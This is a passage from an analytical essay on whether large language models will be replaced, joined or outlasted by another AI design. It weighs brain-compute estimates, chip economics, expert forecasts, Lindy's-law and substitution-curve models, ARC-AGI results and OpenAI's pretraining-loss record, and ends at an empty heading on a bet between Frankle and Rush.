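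| Estimate | Operations per second | Number of RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | about 1 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 12 |
| Top of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 |
| Median of 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus, as of Byrnes's post | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 12 million |

The last column counts only arithmetic. Carlsmith leaves out memory, bandwidth and training, and warns that his figures don't show which actual computers could match a brain. The speed of the GPU is the only number behind the table that is known exactly. Neuroscientists have roughly measured how many synapses the brain has and how often they pass on signals. The number of operations per signal is conjecture, and it accounts for a hundredfold difference within Carlsmith's range.

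In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes extends the estimate to training. He expects a human-level system to need only about one gaming GPU even to learn everything from scratch, and a thousand times less training computation than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. He also expects training to take perhaps two weeks. These figures are consistent only if the work can be spread over many chips or the system needs much less computing power than his upper bound. At that bound, 10¹⁴ operations per second, completing 20 years of human-speed learning in two weeks would take about 520 GPUs of roughly that speed, running in parallel with no loss of efficiency.

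### What a cheap general system would do to small LLMs

If Byrnes is right, the saving from trying a cheap language model first almost disappears. An RTX 4090 cost about $1,600 new and draws up to 450 watts. Over three years of continuous use, the card and its electricity (at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour) cost about 11 cents an hour. A general system that took a minute on this card to read each of an insurer's claim letters would cost about a fifth of a cent per letter. In the earlier example, a language model cost one cent per letter and checking its answer cost another two. Even if the model were free, the check would cost more than sending the letter to the general system.

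Phones and appliances would be the exception. A phone can't supply the 450 watts an RTX 4090 draws, and its memory bandwidth is far below the card's 1,000 GB per second. Until phones improved or researchers shrank the general system further, a small LLM could still handle dictation or translation offline.

### Objections to the estimate

Several readers of Byrnes's post objected that he had counted the wrong thing. One pointed out that GPUs reach their advertised speed only when they multiply large, full tables of numbers, whereas each nerve cell connects to very few others. A GPU would waste most of its computation on connections that don't exist. This reader estimated that memory bandwidth alone would require about 100 RTX 4090s to run a model with 10¹⁴ synapses. Another reader estimated that, at one byte per synapse, a model would need 68 terabytes of memory, which is the capacity of 850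 data-center GPUs with 80 GB each.

Byrnes answers that synapses hold far less information than this. By his first estimate, the brain stores only about 0.001 bits per synapse, because many synapses repeat the same knowledge. For example, the visual cortex has to learn edge detection separately for each part of the visual field, while a program can learn it once and apply it everywhere.

The critics reply that compact storage requires extra computation, since a compressed model has to use all its weights for every answer. Byrnes doubts that the brain uses more storage to save computation. He calculates that one round of processing in GPT-3 takes about a tenth as many operations as the brain's language areas perform in a third of a second. The comparison is very loose, because nobody knows whether the two do the same amount of useful work.

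Byrnes's biggest doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and build a general system by brute force instead. The first such systems could then be very expensive, even if cheap ones were possible. LLMs would keep the work they do cheaply until somebody found the principle.

Brain estimates also can't show the minimum hardware needed. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that a program with a network smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than any human. Some valuable scientific work might likewise need much less than a human brain. But all these figures assume the right software, which nobody has written.

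### Chips and data centers for LLMs

The hardware that companies already own affects which designs researchers can develop. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. The main methods existed by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at the huge numbers of simple multiplications that networks need. GPUs, developed for graphics, handled them well. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two cores and four GPUs.

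Hooker suggests that capsule networks may be a later example of an idea held back by hardware. Researchers designed them to recognize objects from different angles and represent how parts fit together. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. This doesn't show that capsule networks were better than the designs that became standard, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know what would have happened on other hardware.

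*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could hold back text diffusion models. But Gemini Diffusion's high speed suggests that diffusion models run well on current chips. They generate text in fewer passes than autoregressive models, so the chip loads the weights from memory less often, which speeds up generation when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck.

Some startups have built much more specialized chips. In June 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers, and said that a server with eight of them would generate more than 500,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In February 2026 Taalas presented a chip with a single model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, wired into its circuits, and reported about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. A conventional chip that fetched 4 GB per token would need a bandwidth of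 68,000 GB per second to match this.

A chip with a model built into its circuits can't learn by changing the model's weights, and a new model needs a new chip. That may not matter for a talking appliance. Such chips would also favor the coexistence of LLMs and AGI in a way that GPUs don't, because their owners couldn't use them for anything else. The owners would have a reason to keep selling an old LLM's output as long as it earned more than the electricity and upkeep cost.

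Data centers full of GPUs could switch to many other designs, such as V-JEPA 2, LLaDA and Kimi Linear, which rely on the same kind of arithmetic as ordinary LLMs. It is unknown whether GPUs would suit Byrnes's brain-like AGI, because nobody has its algorithm, and the objection about sparse connections could be right. But a design that ran on one GPU could spread quickly, because a data center with 100,000 GPUs could run 100,000 copies as soon as its owner stopped serving LLMs. The investment in GPUs would then speed up the replacement of LLMs.

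The hardware lottery could still delay the discovery of a new design if researchers avoid ideas that run badly on GPUs. Byrnes expects the discovery to come from people who experiment with small models, who don't need a large data center. But they mostly use GPUs, so the lottery affects them too.

Dettmers warns that data centers could lose value and become a burden to their owners if new methods improve models more than extra computing does, or if better software lets small companies run large models as cheaply as the leading laboratories. This would hurt companies that sell access to LLMs but might not reduce their use, since open models could run on the same chips at lower prices.

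Designers of specialized chips take a similar risk. Hooker reports that a new generation of chips typically takes two to three years to develop, costs $30 million to $80 million, and pays off only if its use lasts more than three years. A company that starts work on a transformer-only chip in 2027 is therefore betting that customers will still want transformers in 2032 or 2033.

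## How soon a replacement could come

At Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun predicted a revolution in AI within three to five years, which means between January 2028 and January 2030. He said nobody sensible would then go on using LLMs, "at least not as the central component of an AI system", according to AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). If he is right, a company that starts designing a transformer-only chip in 2027 will have made a bad investment. Few other well-known forecasts cover the fate of LLMs, because most are about when AGI will arrive.

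### What the dated predictions cover

Part of LeCun's forecast was conditional. He said new systems of "a completely different paradigm" would exist in three to five years if his team, then at Meta, carried out its plan successfully and on the timetable he hoped for.

LeCun is far more cautious about human-level AI. In April 2026 he said that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path toward it (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). If both forecasts are right, something less than AGI will displace LLMs from their central place before AGI exists.

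In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, Steven Byrnes wrote that the next AI paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", but that nobody really knows. Until then, he expects LLMs to become better, cheaper and far more widespread. He thinks the new design would go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, so LLMs might not decline before AGI arrives.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis estimated that AGI was five to ten years away. Kahn also reports that he gave it a 50% chance of arriving "within the decade", which could mean by 2030 or by 2036. By October he had moved his forecast up to 2028 or 2029. He expects large models to be part of the final system, so he is not predicting that LLMs will disappear by any of these dates.

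The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

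| Forecast | What should happen | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2025 | LLMs stop being the central component of AI systems | 2028 to 2030 | Fate of LLMs |
| LeCun, April 2026 | At best, a good path to human-level AI | 2031 | AGI |
| Byrnes, June 2025 | The next paradigm arrives and soon leads to superintelligence | 2030 to 2050 | Both |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AGI | 2031 to 2036 | AGI |
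| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | AGI |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 | Ability of AI |

The AI Futures Project's forecast is indirect evidence for continuation, because it extrapolates from the progress of a company that builds LLMs. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from these figures that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast.

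Their record is a reason not to rely on the exact year. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one member's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both revisions were toward earlier dates, but such large changes within a few months show how little the data constrain the forecast.

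### What the surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report it published in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 475 people took part, 67% from academia and 53% from North America. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun.

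The question had no deadline, though, and was not about LLMs being replaced. "Current AI approaches" include more than LLMs, and "scaling up" leaves out most of what developers do to improve them. Hassabis could have answered "unlikely" and still expected the final system to include an LLM.

The 76% may come from a small number of people, because respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) states that 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, and warns that this group was self-selected. Another 36% figure is given for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the AGI questions attracted a similar share, about 150 to 170 people answered them. The survey also predates the mathematical results of 2026.

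More than 60% of respondents thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, or based on explicit rules and logic. Nobody has a good way to measure such a share. AlphaGeometry, for example, uses both a language model and a symbolic deduction engine to solve olympiad geometry problems.

Two reviews show how much disagreement a majority like this can hide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the skeptics of scaling as a broad camp, united only by the belief that current approaches have limits which scaling alone can't overcome. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe, a large transformer with fixed weights after training, is not enough for human-level AGI. But it counts continual learning, working memory and training in interactive environments as evolutions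 of the current paradigm, so a researcher who expects only these changes is predicting better LLMs. For a real shift, it suggests analog computing, networks that imitate the electrical pulses of nerve cells, or explicit world models.

### Estimating from the age of the transformer

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate when a replacement could come without judging any particular design. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

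Suppose that a design will stay in the lead for T years in all, and that we are looking at it at a random moment in that period. The share of its time that has already passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The design lasts at least s more years if t/T is no greater than t/(t + s), so

P(at least s more years) = t/(t + s)

The probability that a technology already t years old lasts another s years is one half when s = t and three quarters when s = t/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Alexander expects nine more years before an equally revolutionary advance, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Those three years end in 2029, at about the same time as LeCun's deadline.

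The distribution has a very long tail. The same formula gives a 25% chance that nothing comparable appears for at least 27 years and a 10% chance that it takes at least 81 years.

Alexander also lists earlier and later landmarks on the way to current LLMs. Applying the formula to each of them shows how much depends on the starting date:

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | Even chance within | Chance within three years |
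|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 60% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 43% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 25% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 16% |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 5% |

The right row depends on how different the successor has to be. LeCun wants to keep deep learning but give up LLMs, so 2017 is a reasonable start for his proposal. Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which may be closer in scale to the change in 2010. A new network design that still learned by predicting text would replace the transformer, but it would still be an LLM by the definition used here. The 25% therefore overestimates the chance that something other than an LLM takes the lead.

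We are also probably not looking at a random moment. People started asking what would replace LLMs because LLMs had become so successful, and research has grown enormously since 2017. Alexander thinks this growth more than makes up for the easiest ideas already having been found, so he treats the formula as an upper limit on the wait.

Measuring the transformer's age in research effort instead of years supports him. If yearly effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, the field will match its total effort so far in another 2.7 years. The even chance of replacement would then come after 2.7 years instead of nine, and the 25% chance after about 13 months. However, most of that effort goes into improving LLMs, and only the part spent looking for alternatives should count.

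Another problem is that Alexander uses the formula to predict when a successor will be invented, which may be long before people stop using LLMs. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that most of those five years went into scaling up, and that laboratories could now give a promising design enough computing power almost at once. The successor may also already exist without anyone recognizing it. Byrnes points out that deep learning was still a neglected field in 2012.

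### Whether laboratories would switch

Alexander also argues that the leading laboratories have no reason to risk switching to a new paradigm, because LLMs still turn more computing into better results. In the past, he writes, new paradigms proved useful when the old one could no longer do this. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried existing alternatives, after which progress would continue from where it had stopped.

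LeCun considers the same behavior a fault, saying in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* that everyone in Silicon Valley follows one recipe for fear of falling behind. METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic suggests that this pressure grew in 2026. If Alexander is right, LeCun's forecast for 2028 to 2030 depends on LLM progress slowing soon, and there is little sign of that.

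Some laboratories may already be looking for alternatives in case scaling large language models fails. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that companies racing to build AGI must already be working on every available approach, and asked what else Ilya Sutskever's company could be doing. The reader agreed that most researchers would not join the search until scaling failed.

Byrnes doesn't think the laboratories' choice matters much, because he expects the discovery to come from people working with small models. He thinks that once the discovery produced anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, without the approval of a company that sells LLMs.

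He also rejects the idea that progress would continue from where LLMs stopped. A 2020 study of scaling found that transformers and LSTMs, the main recurrent design before them, improved along different curves as they grew. He argues that a new learning algorithm would have its own curve, so no one can predict its performance from the record of LLMs.

The most detailed reply to Byrnes came from a commenter on his post. The commenter argues that someone will have a weaker version before anyone has the complete design, and that people will combine it with LLMs to get results sooner. The commenter expects a system on a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The basic idea of modern LLMs would fit into a 30-page guide, but making them as good as they are took years of work.

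The two also disagree about what happened in games. Byrnes points to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. He says that it took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little to get far beyond it. The commenter estimates that the second step took 30 to 300 times as much computing, and adds that programs in general took many years to pass through the range of human skill in both games. If new designs improve this gradually, LLMs would probably spend some time as components before anything replaced them.

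A small team would also have trouble getting noticed. Byrnes himself expects the next paradigm to attract little attention or money until it can do things that LLMs can't. AMI Labs raised a billion dollars before it had shown this, but it had the advantage of LeCun's unusual fame.

### Whether language models will find their successor

If LLMs take over AI research in 2027, that research will include the search for a better design. Byrnes expects LLMs to be only research tools and compares them to search engines and programming libraries.

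Language models' research record in 2026 is mixed. Claude contributed a key suggestion to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which goes beyond looking up information. But in Epoch AI's tests, the models' research reused existing ideas. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's existing training code but did not change what the network learns. New network designs are harder to evaluate than faster code because a design may perform worse than a transformer at small scale but better at large scale.

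If AI nevertheless speeds up the search for new designs by a factor of 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues estimate it has sped up progress at Anthropic, then dividing Alexander's waiting times by 1.7 gives a 25% chance of a successor within about 21 months and an even chance within 5.3 years. These dates are probably too early, because the estimate is for one company's overall progress, which consists mostly of better LLMs.

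Automated research could even delay the replacement of LLMs. The automated researchers that might invent a new design would also improve the existing one, and each improvement would make switching harder to justify. Which effect is stronger depends on how companies divide their computing power between the two tasks.

### Two earlier changes in machine learning

Older designs have disappeared quickly in some fields and survived in others. In language processing, transformers replaced recurrent networks within a few years. Google Translate switched to recurrent networks in late 2016, only months before *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. After three and a half days of training on eight GPUs, the transformer beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by more than two points on the usual 100-point scale. A recurrent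 model called ELMo still set records on tests of language understanding in early 2018, but BERT, a transformer, overtook it that October.

The transformer replaced recurrent networks mainly because it could learn from all the tokens of a training text at once. A recurrent network has to process them in order, which leaves most of a GPU idle. The training text, tasks and chips stayed the same, so developers had little reason to keep the old design.

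Even this change went through a mixed stage. By 2020 Google Translate used a transformer to read the sentence and a recurrent network to write the translation, because a recurrent network was faster than a transformer at that step and almost as good. Recurrence has since partly returned in the fixed-size memory of models such as Kimi Linear.

Tables of data, such as a bank's records of loans, are a different case. The standard method there is boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, for example whether the applicant earns less than $40,000, and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. Boosting adds many small trees, each trained on the errors that the earlier ones left:

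F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν h_m(x)

Here F is the combined prediction, h_m is the new tree, and ν is a small number that limits how much each tree can change the result.

Neural networks took over image recognition after 2012, but boosted trees remained in use for tabular data. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared the two on 45 datasets and found that trees were still better on medium-sized ones of about 10,000 rows. Irrelevant columns hurt the neural networks' accuracy more, and the networks had trouble fitting abrupt jumps, such as a rule that changes at a certain income. Trees also train in seconds or minutes on an ordinary processor.

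This coexistence may eventually end. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented TabPFN, a transformer trained on artificial tables. TabPFN beat boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, but by then trees had remained in use for more than a decade after the rise of deep learning.

Boosted trees lasted because they were better on a particular kind of data, and their low cost also helped. By analogy, LLMs would be most likely to last if their successor were strong in other areas, such as video and robot control, as JEPA has been so far. A successor that learned from text more efficiently than LLMs and ran on the same chips would probably replace them as quickly as transformers replaced recurrent networks.

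### The substitution curve

Once a successor has customers, a simple formula can estimate how fast it will spread. In *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change* (1971), Fisher and Pry looked at 17 replacements, such as detergent for soap and synthetic for natural fibers. The new product's share f of the market usually followed an S-shaped logistic curve:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

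Here t₀ is the date when the share reaches one half, and b determines the speed. Growth is slow at first because few people use the new product, and it slows again at the end because few are left to convert. The value of ln[f/(1 − f)] rises linearly with time, so two measurements are enough to draw the whole curve.

Suppose that a new design handled 1% of all AI requests in 2029 and 5% in 2030. If its share followed a logistic curve, the log-odds of that share would rise by 1.65 a year, and the design would reach 50% of requests late in 2031 and 90% early in 2033. If the 2030 figure were 3% instead, it would reach 50% early in 2033 and 90% early in 2035. A difference of two percentage points in one early measurement would therefore shift these dates by about one to two years.

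The formula can't predict when the process will start. No rival to LLMs has a measurable share of the requests they handle today, so the curve has no starting point. The formula also assumes that a replacement, once under way, will be complete. Replacement was nearly complete for recurrent networks in language processing, but not for boosted trees. Analysts can add a ceiling K, giving f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀))), but the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

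The old product can also improve, perhaps because it has a new competitor, and a third product can overtake both. Use of LLMs can grow even while their share falls. If AI requests grew tenfold while the share of LLMs dropped from 100% to 30%, people would send LLMs three times as many requests as before.

Byrnes's scenario doesn't fit the curve. He expects the new design to reach superintelligence before its developers offer it to customers, so its market share would be close to zero until then. LeCun's forecast fits better, because companies could adopt world models one product at a time. A rival growing along the curve as fast as in the 5% example would need about 1% of the market by the spring of 2027 for LLMs to lose even half of it by January 2030.

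## What would count as evidence

Growth in another design's market share would be clear evidence that LLMs were being displaced, but it would come late. Other observations could favor one of the four outcomes sooner, if they are likely when that outcome is coming and unlikely when it is not. Falling LLM prices are not evidence for either replacement or continuation, because prices will probably keep falling in both cases.

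| Observation | Outcome it would favor | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A system without an LLM matches LLMs at programming, mathematics or office work with equal computing | Replacement | Not seen |
| Another design improves much faster than LLMs as computing grows | Replacement | Unknown for general tasks; JEPA learned faster than next-token prediction on one narrow test |
| A hybrid system does almost as well without its LLM | Replacement | Not seen; robots did much worse without a pretrained backbone |
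| A hybrid fails without its LLM and also without its other learned network | Component | True of π₀, which controls robots |
| LLM progress stops for a year or more while spending keeps growing | Replacement or component | No sign of it |
| LLMs become reliable at work that no program can check, without a second learned network | Continuation | Improving but still weak |
| Small or old LLMs keep their work after a general system appears | Coexistence | Impossible to know yet |

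### Comparing designs on equal terms

A new design usually gets far less money and engineering than LLMs do, so it may lose a comparison even if it is better. Researchers can allow for this by measuring how fast each design improves. In many networks, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks as a power of the computing C spent on training:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the loss that remains however much computing developers use, A sets the level of the curve, and α determines how fast it falls. Suppose that a new design has the same L∞ as an LLM but 20% more removable loss at today's scale, and that its exponent β is larger than α. It catches up once developers give both designs more computing by the factor

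1.2^(1/(β − α))

If α is 0.05 and β is 0.10, this factor is 38, which developers could reach in a few years. With the same α, the factor is about 9,100 if β is 0.07 and about 80 million if β is 0.06. A slightly steeper curve would therefore have no practical effect for a long time. Researchers also have to measure the curve at several scales, since a design can do well in small tests and fall short later, as mixed attention did for MiniMax.

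The formula works only if both designs are measured with the same kind of loss. JEPA doesn't assign probabilities to tokens, so researchers would have to compare how well it and LLMs perform tasks. They would also have to train both on the same data, because gains from better data can easily be mistaken for gains from a better design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the computing needed for a given result 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold.

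These models were small, trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, but the figures provide a rough benchmark for judging a rival. Six years of changes to network design, optimization and training settings together reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of four. A rival that reduced it by a factor of ten would stand out if it were trained on identical data, because newer data alone might account for the whole reduction.

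To test a hybrid, developers would have to remove the LLM, retrain the rest with the computing this frees, and compare the result with the original task by task, then do the same for the other learned network. If only the LLM mattered, the system would be an LLM with an unnecessary component, which would favor continuation. The robot comparisons so far don't separate the contribution of language from that of images.

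### The latest ARC-AGI results

The ARC tests come fairly close to a shared test for LLMs and their rivals, since every puzzle has its own rule and requires little prior knowledge. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because that definition includes efficiency, a score is incomplete without its cost. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

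An open model has since come close on much smaller hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open LLM with 176 billion parameters before compression. In each game, the agent tries short series of actions and records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out, but no weights change in response to the test games.

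Some competitors use no LLM. Case and Danger present AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for short programs that explain the examples in a puzzle (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles alone, in an hour and a half on one gaming GPU (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*).

| System | LLM | Test | Score | Cost or hardware |
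|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard software | Yes | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept between requests | Yes | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Frieder's agent | Yes | ARC-AGI-3 | 75.56% | 1 GPU for 9 hours |
| Frieder's agent | Yes | ARC-AGI-2 | 87.22% | 4 GPUs for 12 hours |
| AlexNot | No | ARC-AGI-2 | 13.33% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| Vakde's transformer | No | ARC-AGI-1 | 44% | $0.67 in all |

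The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences in score mean little, but the differences in cost are too large for the choice of puzzles to matter. At $2 per GPU-hour, Frieder's two runs would cost $18 and $96, and the cheaper run would cost about a thousandth as much as Astra's best run.

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% in 2025. Outside the contest, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with software that preserves its reasoning. With the standard software, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

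These results add to the evidence against Chollet's claim about new problems, but they hardly show that no other design could do as well. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is far below the best LLM-based systems but above the previous year's winning score, although the winning score came from the private puzzles. Frieder's LLM originally had about 2,300 times as many parameters. Nobody has yet given a rival design of this kind anything close to the computing used for an LLM, so the two have not been compared at equal computing.

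The approaches can also complement each other. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the neural system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53%. Because AlexNot is ordinary software rather than a learned network, this result is evidence that neural systems benefit from good tools, not that they need a second learned part.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If LLM-based systems stayed near zero on it for a year while a different design made progress, that would be better evidence for replacement than any current result.

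### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average penalty per token that training minimizes.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Because the loss is a logarithm, this means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

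The factor is uncertain. METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI tested the models on little text. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not account for this. If the newer tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token would rise even if the model were no worse. Progress before 2026 would then look slower than it was, and the acceleration would look larger.

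A less dramatic explanation, from LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power at once. Anthropic's data fit this fairly well, because its models' loss kept falling before 2026 and the acceleration since then is less clear. If gw is right, the steep line shows a company catching up, and we shouldn't expect it to continue at the same rate.

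Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as evidence that pretraining has not stopped improving. This holds whether OpenAI found better methods or just used more compute. He would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute, because without that we can't tell how much each contributed.

This loss is only loosely related to what models can do. Mowshowitz observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in ability with almost no change in loss. But in 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, while Techkoll reports that two indexes of ability, from Epoch AI and METR, show no matching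 acceleration. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, and that this can improve benchmark results when the loss hardly changes.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If so, a falling loss means that the source of LLMs' abilities is still growing, which strengthens the record's case for continuation. But the planetary experiments showed that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the law behind its data. The record also contains only OpenAI's own LLMs, so it can't show whether another design would have improved faster.

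### What a plateau would look like

Other measures of LLM progress show no plateau either. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 in August and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, a rise of about 1.2 points a month in both periods. On one test of unusual programming tasks, Epoch AI found steady progress without the acceleration seen in three other measures. That test allows models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning.

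METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at programming. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

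A test can show a plateau just because it has become too easy. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so that test can't show any further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. A real plateau would have to appear on several tests that still leave room for improvement, over at least a year, while developers kept increasing their spending.

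If that happened only in tasks that require judgment, the result would fit Steven Byrnes's revised view of LLMs. It would favor replacement and component over continuation, but it wouldn't distinguish between those two, because a second learned network might supply what the LLM lacked.

### How far one observation should move a reader

Bayes' rule shows how strong a piece of evidence is. The odds of replacement (R) against continuation (C) after an observation E are

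P(R | E) / P(C | E) = [P(R) / P(C)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | C)]

Suppose a reader considers only these two outcomes and starts with odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% chance of replacement. That is the probability Astral Codex Ten gives to an advance as big as the transformer within three years. The reader then learns that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. If LLMs are on their way to becoming the general system, the chance of such an acceleration might have been 40%. If another design is going to replace them, it might have been 30%, since LLMs can go on improving until a rival overtakes them. Then

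1/3 × 0.30/0.40 = 1/4

The chance of replacement has dropped from 25% to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the reader accepts gw's explanation, the acceleration was about equally likely whether language models are replaced or persist, so the estimate should hardly change.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that LLMs will be replaced. Suppose also that the chance of a system without an LLM matching the best LLMs at programming, with equal computing power, before the end of 2028 is 50% if LLMs will be replaced and 5% if they will persist. If such a system appeared by then, the chance of replacement would rise to 77%. If none did, it would fall to 15%.

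All these probabilities are guesses, and different guesses would give different results. The calculation still shows why the loss data justify only a small adjustment, because they are almost equally likely under either outcome. OpenAI's loss, Epoch's index and METR's task lengths partly describe the same models, so treating them as three independent observations of equal strength would count some of the same progress more than once. That would reduce the chance of replacement to 12%, which is too low.

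### The bet between Frankle and Rush

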